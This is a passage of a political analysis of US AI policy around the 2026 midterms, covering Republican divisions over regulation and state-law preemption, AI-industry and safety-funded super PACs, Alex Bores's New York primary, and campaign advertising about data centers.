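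Leicht considers chip exports the clearest conflict between national security and economic interests on the right. But a Republican can support strict export controls without caring about AI risk, because the controls affect which country gets powerful AI and don't restrict how American developers build it.

A few people in this camp do worry about the technology itself. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told the House committee on competition with China that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived." He wanted America to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but also to be open to narrow talks on superintelligence, and perhaps to a deal if each country could verify what the other was doing. Conservatives who dislike domestic regulation might accept this, since Ronald Reagan also combined a military build-up with arms control.

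### Light federal rules

Jay Obernolte of California led the last House task force on AI and is the Republican author of the Frontier Act. In April 2026, he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for whistleblowers.

His partnership with Trahan is under strain. By the end of November he had not agreed to her changes to the Frontier Act, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. If she does, the leading bill on AI risk will have only a Democratic sponsor. That could help Democrats make the issue their own but would make a law less likely while Trump is president.

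Irwin (2026) calls Nathaniel Moran of Texas arguably the most proactive House Republican on AI safety in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign ...?* Moran is hiring what appears to be the first aide in any House member's personal office to work only on AI. In July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, he and Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

That bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test of an unreleased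 model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, co-sponsored a stricter proposal with Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, on 10 November. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine certain powerful models for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers before release. The agency would have 30 days, the same period as in Trump's voluntary review, with a possible extension of another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

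These legislators are still a small minority of their party. Moran co-chairs the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members started on 19 November to prepare bills and respond quickly to AI incidents. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. But joining a caucus carries much less political risk than voting to override a veto.

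### The fight over state laws

Preemption, a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws, has tested Republican unity more than any other AI policy. Technology companies want one national rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

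In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into their main budget bill. Senate rules let them pass the bill without Democratic votes, so the ban depended on Republican support. Hawley was one of the first to call for removing the ban. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounts that seventeen Republican governors told congressional leaders they supported Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" but could not accept a provision that took away states' powers to protect their citizens.

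Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to save her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, along with laws that protect children online. She negotiated a five-year ban on state AI laws with exceptions, then abandoned the compromise and helped lead an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

That margin exaggerates how many Republicans opposed preemption. Once the ban was sure to fail, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it, and even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. But the White House and the industry had failed to hold together a Republican majority for one of their priorities, and many of the rebels supported the rest of Trump's program.

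Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they hoped to use the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump backed them and warned that China would "easily catch us" if every state had its own rules. Congress left preemption out of that bill too.

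Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws, although the privacy group EPIC argued that the agency had no authority to decide this (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

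The White House also intervened against a bill by a Republican, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia. It would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died there. In June Fiefia won 69.5 percent of the vote in a Republican primary against a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Other issues may have decided the primary, but defying the White House on AI did not prevent him from winning.

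Obernolte has looked for a compromise. In June 2026 he and Trahan circulated a draft that would have blocked state AI rules for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The Frontier Act replaced the three-year block with a narrower ban on new state rules about developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports.

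Most Republicans who defended state laws talked about children, fraud and local control. Their victory also protected California's law on frontier models, but few of them had fought for that. Fiefia is an exception. He said in December that states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while Washington deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A Republican could therefore support federal action on AI risk and still oppose broad preemption.

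### Where JD Vance stands

Vice President JD Vance is hard to place, because he has used both the White House's arguments and the populists'. In February 2025 he told European leaders in Paris that excessive regulation could hold AI back, and that AI would never replace human beings. According to Stokel-Walker, he gave four priorities there: American leadership, light regulation, no ideological censorship by AI systems, and benefits for American workers.

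In September 2026, when executives asked the government to oversee them, Vance said the request felt like a "Trojan horse". He suspected that large companies wanted rules their smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Andreessen makes the same argument against regulation, but it also appeals to populists who distrust big companies.

By 1 December he sounded much closer to Hawley. In a speech at Samford University in Alabama, he warned that robots could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country. CNews' *Вице-президент США* (2026), a Russian report, quotes the passage at length. It adds that he still expected AI to create great prosperity and said the outcome would depend on Americans' decisions. He also asked Congress to protect free speech from AI.

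The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* contrasts this with what he said in Paris, but he had already raised censorship and workers there. The larger changes are that he now describes a serious economic danger and wants Congress to pass a law. Even so, he told the students that superintelligence would be "just fine" as long as man is "in control of the robots". The dangers he described were inequality and censorship, and he proposed no tests or limits for frontier models, so he was not using "control" as safety researchers do.

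Vance has reasons to stay ambiguous on AI. Silicon Valley investors helped build his career, and he hopes to inherit Trump's working-class voters. He would also probably need Trump's endorsement to win the nomination in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Vance tells Republicans to ‘stop licking our wounds’ after losses*. He can criticize technology companies over wages and free speech without contradicting Trump about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

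### Defying a president of one's own party

Republicans have defied Trump over state laws and are challenging him over chip exports. But blocking something a president wants is easier than passing something he opposes. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. On the latest count, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all voted together, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Republicans who helped found the safety caucus would supply fewer than a quarter of those 31 votes.

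Supporters could instead attach a measure to a bill that Trump wants to sign, as Republicans are trying to do with chip exports. This might work for mandatory testing, but it would do little for the party's reputation. Voters rarely notice one section of a defense bill, and Trump could keep calling the danger a hoax.

Trump also influences what Republican voters think. Conservative Republicans have grown less worried about AI since 2023, and a candidate who campaigned on AI risk now would have to persuade people who hear the opposite from their president. A disaster could change that quickly, because Republicans in Congress would want to show voters that they had acted. Without a disaster, they can still vote for particular safety measures, but the party is unlikely to become known for them while Trump opposes the cause.

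### After Trump leaves office

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from running again. His influence on his party's position will outlast his term because Republicans will choose their next nominee in 2028, while he is still president. If Vance or Rubio won with his support, the new president would have some reason to keep Trump's policy and many of his advisers.

A Democratic victory would free Republicans from defending the White House's record. They were more worried about AI than Democrats were when Joe Biden was president, and could be again. But Republicans in opposition could also attack regulation. Vance has warned that the next Democratic president would preside over "the worst censorship problem" in American history unless Congress acts, and a Republican could easily use that warning to argue against a federal AI department.

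The Republican primary could make AI an issue sooner. DeSantis or Hawley could run against the technology companies, most likely over jobs and electricity bills, and challenge Vance to choose between his donors and his voters. Ryan Girdusky, a consultant who helped run a super PAC for Vance in 2022, called AI his "big fear" for Republicans because he expected them to lose votes if people lost their jobs to it.

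A candidate who wanted to act on AI risk could avoid an open break with Trump by starting from the Accord, which Trump has already signed. It promises outside audits and models that do not hack other systems, and it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

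## Industry super PACs as a deterrent

Candidates in either party who want to campaign on AI risk have to consider that the AI industry might pay to defeat them. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but are not allowed to coordinate with candidates. A super PAC can spend heavily against one candidate to deter others from raising the subject.

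The cryptocurrency industry showed how a super PAC could deter politicians. In early 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by crypto companies, spent about $10 million on ads against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California, although crypto had never been one of her main subjects. The ads attacked her over campaign donations and did not mention crypto. She came third in the primary. She might have lost anyway, because Adam Schiff had far more money and was ahead in the polls. But other politicians could not be sure of that, and many would rather avoid becoming a target themselves.

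Fairshake spent more than $133 million on the 2024 elections, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026). Over $40 million of that was spent to oppose Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost his seat. This approach costs less than fighting every opponent, because the industry pays for only a few attacks and other politicians hear about them.

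### Leading the Future and Meta

AI investors launched their own version, Leading the Future, in August 2025. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traces $125 million of its funding to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), the Brockmans gave $25 million and the rest of the money had ties to Andreessen Horowitz, which holds a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI says it is independent of the group.

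Leading the Future wants a single federal standard for AI in place of state laws. Its aims include punishing lawmakers who push state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, runs it with Josh Vlasto, a Democrat and former Fairshake spokesman (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Vlasto had also worked for Chuck Schumer, which made the White House furious. A person familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

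Leading the Future mostly passes its money to other super PACs. It had paid out about $52 million by early November 2026, including $20 million to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

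Meta set up a separate super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to fight state-level regulation (Gold, in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). It also gave $1.37 million to a Texas group called Forge the Future, according to the tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*. Both sides of the argument over regulation got involved in state races, Chenoweth (2026) reported from Arizona in August (*AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). A sum that few people would notice in a Senate campaign can pay for most of the advertising in a state legislative race.

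### Advertisements about other subjects

Few viewers of the networks' ads could have guessed what the donors wanted. Koltai studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Leading the Future paid for a Think Big ad in Utah that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and an American Mission ad in Texas that called Chris Gober, a Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Its main rival, Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, did much the same in Texas with ads for a Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, and a Democrat, Colin Allred, and none of the four ads mentioned AI.

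The networks have good reasons to leave AI out of their ads. Voters rank it far below the cost of living, so an ad about something else will usually win more votes. The industry's position is also unpopular, so an ad explaining it could hurt the candidate it was meant to help. On Petrocik's theory of issue ownership, talking about AI would also lead voters to give it more weight when choosing a candidate, which an unpopular industry should want to avoid.

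Politicians can understand the threat even when an attack ad doesn't mention AI, because they can learn from federal filings and the news who paid for the ad and which bill its target had sponsored. Voters learn nothing from such an ad about where the candidates or their parties stand on frontier AI.

### When silence pays

A candidate's choice can be written as a simple comparison. Suppose that raising AI risk would gain a candidate *b* percentage points of the vote. The industry might respond by attacking the candidate, with probability *q*, and an attack would cost *c* points. Raising the issue pays if

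b > q × c

If *b* is 1 point, *q* is 0.3 and *c* is 4 points, the expected loss is 1.2 points and the candidate does better to stay silent. If a friendly super PAC answers the attack and halves the damage to 2 points, the expected loss falls to 0.6 points and the candidate does better to speak. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *b*, *q* or *c* for AI. Candidates have to guess them from a handful of famous cases such as Porter's.

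A candidate's chance of being attacked also depends on how many others raise AI risk. Suppose the industry can afford three big attacks. If ten candidates raise the issue, each has a 0.3 chance of being a target. If 20 do, the chance falls to 0.15 and the expected loss is 0.6 points, even without counter-spending. A party could therefore weaken the deterrent by getting many of its candidates to raise AI risk together.

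The model leaves out how close the race is and how an attack can help its target. A candidate who is 20 points ahead can ignore a loss of 4 points, and one who is 20 points behind may welcome the attention. An attack can also bring in a lot of donations and press coverage, as it did for Leading the Future's first target, so *c* could be negative.

### Alex Bores in New York

New York's 12th congressional district covers much of Manhattan and is safely Democratic, so the Democratic primary decides who represents it. Jerry Nadler was retiring after more than 30 years in Congress. One of the candidates to replace him was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman with a graduate degree in computer science who had worked for the data company Palantir.

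Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The version the legislature passed required AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state, and ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in losses. Bores also ran on AI risk, proposing independent testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch. In April 2026 he added a plan to tax AI and pay the money out to the public, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

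Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that he was not close to being the frontrunner. Unlike most of the network's ads, the first one against Bores was about AI, and claimed that his regulations would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. It also said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto executive, were backing him, but Popular Information found this to be inaccurate. Later ads attacked his work for Palantir and the donations he had taken from its employees. This was an odd criticism because a Palantir co-founder was one of the network's own donors, but it probably worked better with Manhattan Democrats than a warning about innovation.

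The network spent just over $8 million against him. Supporters of AI regulation responded with more than $19 million. According to Transformer's count soon after the primary, over $13 million of this came from Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic arm of Public First. Another $3.3 million came from You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, whose backers included AI workers. Employees of AI companies gave more than $450,000 directly to his campaign.

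Bores lost on 23 June. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with about 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 34 or 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with about 11 percent (Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*).

Bores lost by four or five points, and the industry's $8 million of attacks could plausibly account for that margin. But Lasher also had Nadler, who had employed him and wanted him as his successor, an endorsement from Hochul, and at least $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. If Bloomberg's money is counted with the industry's, the two sides spent nearly the same amount, about $18 million against Bores or for Lasher and $19 million for Bores.

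Bores also did better as the race went on. His odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent on the day before the vote. Lasher's odds also rose, from 61 to 68 percent, so some of Bores's gain came from other candidates losing ground. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind Lasher, while polls in May had the two within four points of each other. Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

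Bores's message may have had limited appeal, but the primary was a poor test of it because Lasher was not an ally of the industry. Lasher supported a national moratorium on data center construction and promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either AI company. A voter worried about AI could still have chosen him for his experience. Bores most likely lost because he started well behind a strong local favorite and, although the attack made him better known, did not quite catch up. This offers other candidates little reassurance, since few can expect $19 million of help.

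### The counter-network

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who want AI regulation. Much like its rival, it has a separate group for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. The largest part is Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei personally gave the network another $1 million.

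*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First Action may not spend Anthropic's gift on elections. Federal filings show that the nonprofit passed about $24 million to its three super PACs, less than the $40 million it raised from others, so it could have complied. But the restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for public education, the nonprofit can spend more of its other money on campaigns. The public does not know where most of that other money comes from.

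In terms of the model, Public First tries to reduce *c* by answering attacks. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together try to deter candidates from accepting the industry's help by attacking those who side with it. Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 and had only about $400,000 that summer (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). It later spent more than $1 million each against Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California.

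All five of the group's targets lost in November, as did all six of Tomorrow Together's. Gage warns against reading much into this, because most of them were Republicans running in a very good year for Democrats. Gomez's loss is more informative because he was a Democrat, so his party's performance that year doesn't explain it, but a single race is also weak evidence.

### Conflicting totals

Reports of how much each side spent differ by tens of millions of dollars. A Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV Profit gives more than $63 million for Public First, a figure from the group itself, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Gage uses records from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, and gets much lower totals. A CNBC count, relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, also uses FEC filings but stops at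 20 October.

| Source | What it counts | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | The two main networks' spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Gage | FEC-reported spending for or against candidates, to 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million, including Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together |
| UA.News | FEC-reported spending for or against candidates, to 20 October | About $34 million | About $39 million |

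The FEC figures cover independent expenditures, which are mostly ads, mail and text messages that urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate. The larger totals probably include other costs, such as staff, general advertising about AI, and state races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which would not count as spending on federal candidates. Transfers can also inflate a total, because adding the $40 million that Leading the Future gave Think Big and American Mission to what those two groups then spent would count the same money twice.

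This does not explain why Gage's figure for the industry is lower than CNBC's, even though hers covers two more weeks. The South Carolina Senate race suggests her source, a tracker run by Transformer, misses some spending. The industry supported the Republican senator there, Darline Graham, in the last weeks of the campaign. The tracker shows $3.2 million for this support, NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives $4.8 million. The highest figure combines spending by American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future. Graham lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points.

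According to FEC figures, the safety side spent more than the industry on federal candidates, even though Leading the Future began with a much larger fund. Neither side was among the largest spenders on those elections, who included Fairshake at $166 million and Elon Musk at more than $445 million.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85 percent) won, with two races still undecided at the time of the count. Public First supported 17, of whom 10 (59 percent) won. The industry super PAC had the higher success rate only because it picked candidates who were going to win anyway.

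A group that backs 45 candidates in safe seats and three in close races can lose all three close races and still report a win rate of about 94 percent. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general election races that Gage says it chose, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina.

The network also backed likely winners in primaries. In Texas, American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on another Republican, Jessica Steinmann. Both won more than half the vote, which let them avoid a runoff, and Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that their races were never close. The network also spent money supporting Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma who already had Trump's endorsement (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*).

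Backing a sure winner is an attempt to buy goodwill, and it may work, since a new member of Congress may remember who helped and agree to a meeting. But it provides no evidence that the network can end a career. A better test would be to compare candidates' results with forecasts made before the network spent money.

### What outside money can do

In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on campaign contact. Their best estimate was that it had no effect on whom people vote for in general elections. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet rarely changes that. The experiments mainly tested mail, phone calls and visits, so they are weaker evidence about a long television campaign. In 2022 John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television ads affected election results, and that the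 effect was larger for lesser-known offices than for the presidency.

Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries. Primary candidates belong to the same party, so voters have less information for choosing between them, and an ad can tell them something new. In 2024 AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, spent $20 million supporting the opponents of two Democratic members of Congress, Cori Bush and Jamaal Bowman, and both lost their primaries (The New Republic's *AIPAC Spent a Record Amount on the 2024 Election*). In Montana in 2026, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent.

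Outside spending often fails even in primaries. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary in March 2026, and nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state legislator who had supported regulating both AI and crypto. Both candidates won, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). Across all groups and issues, 54 percent of outside money in the 2026 congressional primaries supported the eventual nominee, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). Like the win rates, this figure is a flawed measure of influence because donors choose their races, but it hardly suggests that money alone decides primaries.

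The *c* in the model is therefore probably small in a general election and larger in a primary. This matters because the strongest advocates for addressing AI risk tend to come from outside their party's leadership, and they have to start in a primary. Deterrence also depends on what candidates believe *c* to be, and many of them may not have read the research.

### Did candidates fall silent?

Deterrence is hard to observe, because a politician who drops a speech about AI risk does not announce it. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out" on AI safety (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). She was describing the super PAC's intention, and no survey or study has yet compared what candidates said before and after the attack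 on Bores.

The public evidence suggests the deterrent was weak in 2026. Buttigieg, Khanna and other possible presidential candidates called for AI regulation within three months of Bores's defeat. Manny Rutinel made his record on AI regulation central to his campaign in Colorado and won a Republican-held seat. Many Democrats also ran against data centers and technology companies, though this is weaker evidence about AI risk. In the model's terms, so many candidates were criticizing the industry by the autumn that it could have punished only a few of them.

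The industry also became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash on hand. This spending pattern is consistent with a retreat, but also with research on persuasion, which gives any careful donor a reason to spend in primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the network concentrated on primaries because it thought its money was more effective there.

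The behavior of the super PAC's donors is better evidence of a retreat. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the donors, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. The crypto industry spent $64 million in the midterms to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won (The Straits Times' *US midterms*). Politicians who saw Brown's 2024 defeat as a warning now have a reason to take it less seriously.

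Candidates cannot refuse a super PAC's help as they can return a check, because the law forbids them from coordinating with it. They can only disown the help, as Lasher did with both networks, or benefit from it and ignore the donors' wishes. Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for him. McAdams, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

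A legislator may be able to work on catastrophic AI risk without becoming a target of Leading the Future, as long as the bill also limits what the states can do. The network supported Jay Obernolte in his primary in June 2026, shortly before he and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act. Obernolte has long wanted federal rules to replace some state ones, which is the network's main demand.

The industry can also lose most of its races and still get much of what it wants. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than Democrats will have on the latest count. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to this threshold after the election. To stop a bill on frontier models, the industry would need only 41 senators to oppose it. It has more than $20 million left over and says it will return in 2028.

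### Safety money from an AI company

The group that did most to protect Bores depends heavily on a company that builds frontier models. Vance's suspicion of large companies that ask for regulation applies to Anthropic as well, and critics on the left ask why anyone should trust one AI company to restrain the others. Lasher dismissed both companies together in his victory speech. Bores's opponents also ran ads attacking him for the support he received from rival PACs, so money meant to limit the damage from attacks gave them something else to attack.

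Anthropic's defenders can answer that the network supported people such as Scott Wiener, who had written binding laws that also apply to Anthropic. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation could more easily have joined Leading the Future. Both sides could be right, since a company can sincerely want safety rules and still prefer the ones that suit it.

Candidates who want more regulation than Anthropic does face a harder problem. AP reported that in the Illinois primaries, both AI networks opposed progressives who called for relatively heavy regulation and higher taxes on the wealthy. In North Carolina, a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, hold off a challenger from the left. Public First may have had other reasons for these choices. Still, a candidate who ran on Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence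 could reasonably expect one network to attack them and the other to give them no help.

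## What the 2026 midterm elections showed

Democrats won the midterms on 3 November 2026, and The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* calls the win their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. The same day, voters in dozens of towns and cities approved limits on data centers. Candidates of both parties had attacked data centers during the campaign, and many commentators concluded that AI was now a winning issue. The evidence that data centers changed votes is weak, and the evidence that AI risk did is weaker still, because few candidates campaigned on it.

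### Advertising about data centers

*Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on ads about data centers during the general election, more than half of it in Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. The figures come from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. When asked, the firm could not identify an ad that made an openly positive case for data centers.

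Other counts give much lower totals. AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026), from August, covers only broadcast ads. The firm tags each ad with at most three issues, so a passing mention of data centers may not count. WYSO's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) describes an NPR analysis of all ads that mentioned data centers in races for governor and Congress. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts Democratic ads about AI and tech company accountability.

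| Source | Period in 2026 | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdImpact | To August | $7.6 million | 73% | 26% |
| WYSO | January to August | Over $45 million | Over $21 million | Over $22 million |
| Tech Oversight | Campaign to late October | About $60 million | All | Not counted |
| Otterbein and Thompson | General election to late October | $173 million | $140 million | $28 million |

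Tech Oversight's count covers more than data centers, but its total is far below $173 million, so it probably missed many ads. By NPR's count, the parties spent almost the same amount until August, although more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia. In the general election, Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by five to one.

Ads like these were almost unknown in earlier elections. Tech Oversight found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024, whereas Democrats used the theme in 136 races in 2026. This comparison exaggerates the change because the 2026 count also includes ads about AI and accountability in general. Still, the ads did become more common, including in small campaigns. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 700 candidates ran digital ads about data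 centers.

Data centers were still a small part of the campaign. In August they ranked 43rd of the 78 issues AdImpact tracks, close to foreign policy. The $173 million is about 1.5 percent of the $11.6 billion AdImpact expected all campaigns to spend over the election cycle. By contrast, Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) found that more than half of the broadcast ads for House and Senate races up to June mentioned the president.

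None of these counts separates out ads about catastrophe or loss of control. Tech Oversight says some candidates warned of AI's dangers, but the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. A typical ad promised that David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, would "stop AI data centers from making your energy bills skyrocket". His Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany, ran an ad calling him "Data center David Crowley" and blaming data centers for dry lakes and paved-over farms. Both candidates were objecting to effects of data centers that don't depend on how safe AI models are.

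### Winners with different messages

Sherrod Brown made data centers a major part of his comeback campaign in Ohio. He called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and blamed him for the more than 200 in the state. Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Brown spent 38 percent of his advertising money in July and August on ads that discussed data centers. Husted had voted for tax breaks for developers, and the Republican Senate campaign committee had warned that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Otterbein and Thompson found that Republicans spent nothing on data center ads in Ohio, so Brown's attack went largely unanswered on the air.

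In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data center construction and beat Governor Greg Abbott. Abbott had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development" before he halted approvals. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, promised only stricter regulation and also won, so promising a moratorium does not seem to have been necessary to win there.

Manny Rutinel's campaign in Colorado came closer to AI risk. He ran on his work for state AI laws, and he wanted independent reviews of models before major releases. Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan also wanted strong federal oversight of AI, but the Republican Mike Rogers attacked him on other grounds. One of Rogers's ads, made with AI, showed El-Sayed and Bernie Sanders inside a Trojan horse with a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not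 going anywhere* (2026) puts spending on AI-generated ads at $187 million, more than 90 percent of it in support of Republicans. That figure covers ads made with AI on any subject, so it doesn't measure spending on ads about data centers.

Byron Donalds, a Republican, won the governorship of Florida with a message similar to Brown's. His committee paid more than $2.5 million for an ad promising that he would protect families from data centers that "jack up utility rates". A voter who cared only about electricity bills would have had little reason to prefer either party's ads.

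Pressure on the issue also came from Republicans. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had been "all in on AI" in 2025. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that he moved toward restrictions after his Republican opponent called him too favorable to technology companies. By early October, Shapiro had spent more than half of his advertising money for the year on ads that mentioned data centers. His new rules cover the approval and development of data centers, not the training of frontier models.

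### The local votes

In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local measures on data centers. By November there were more than 40, about half in Ohio. Opponents of data centers won nearly all of the measures.

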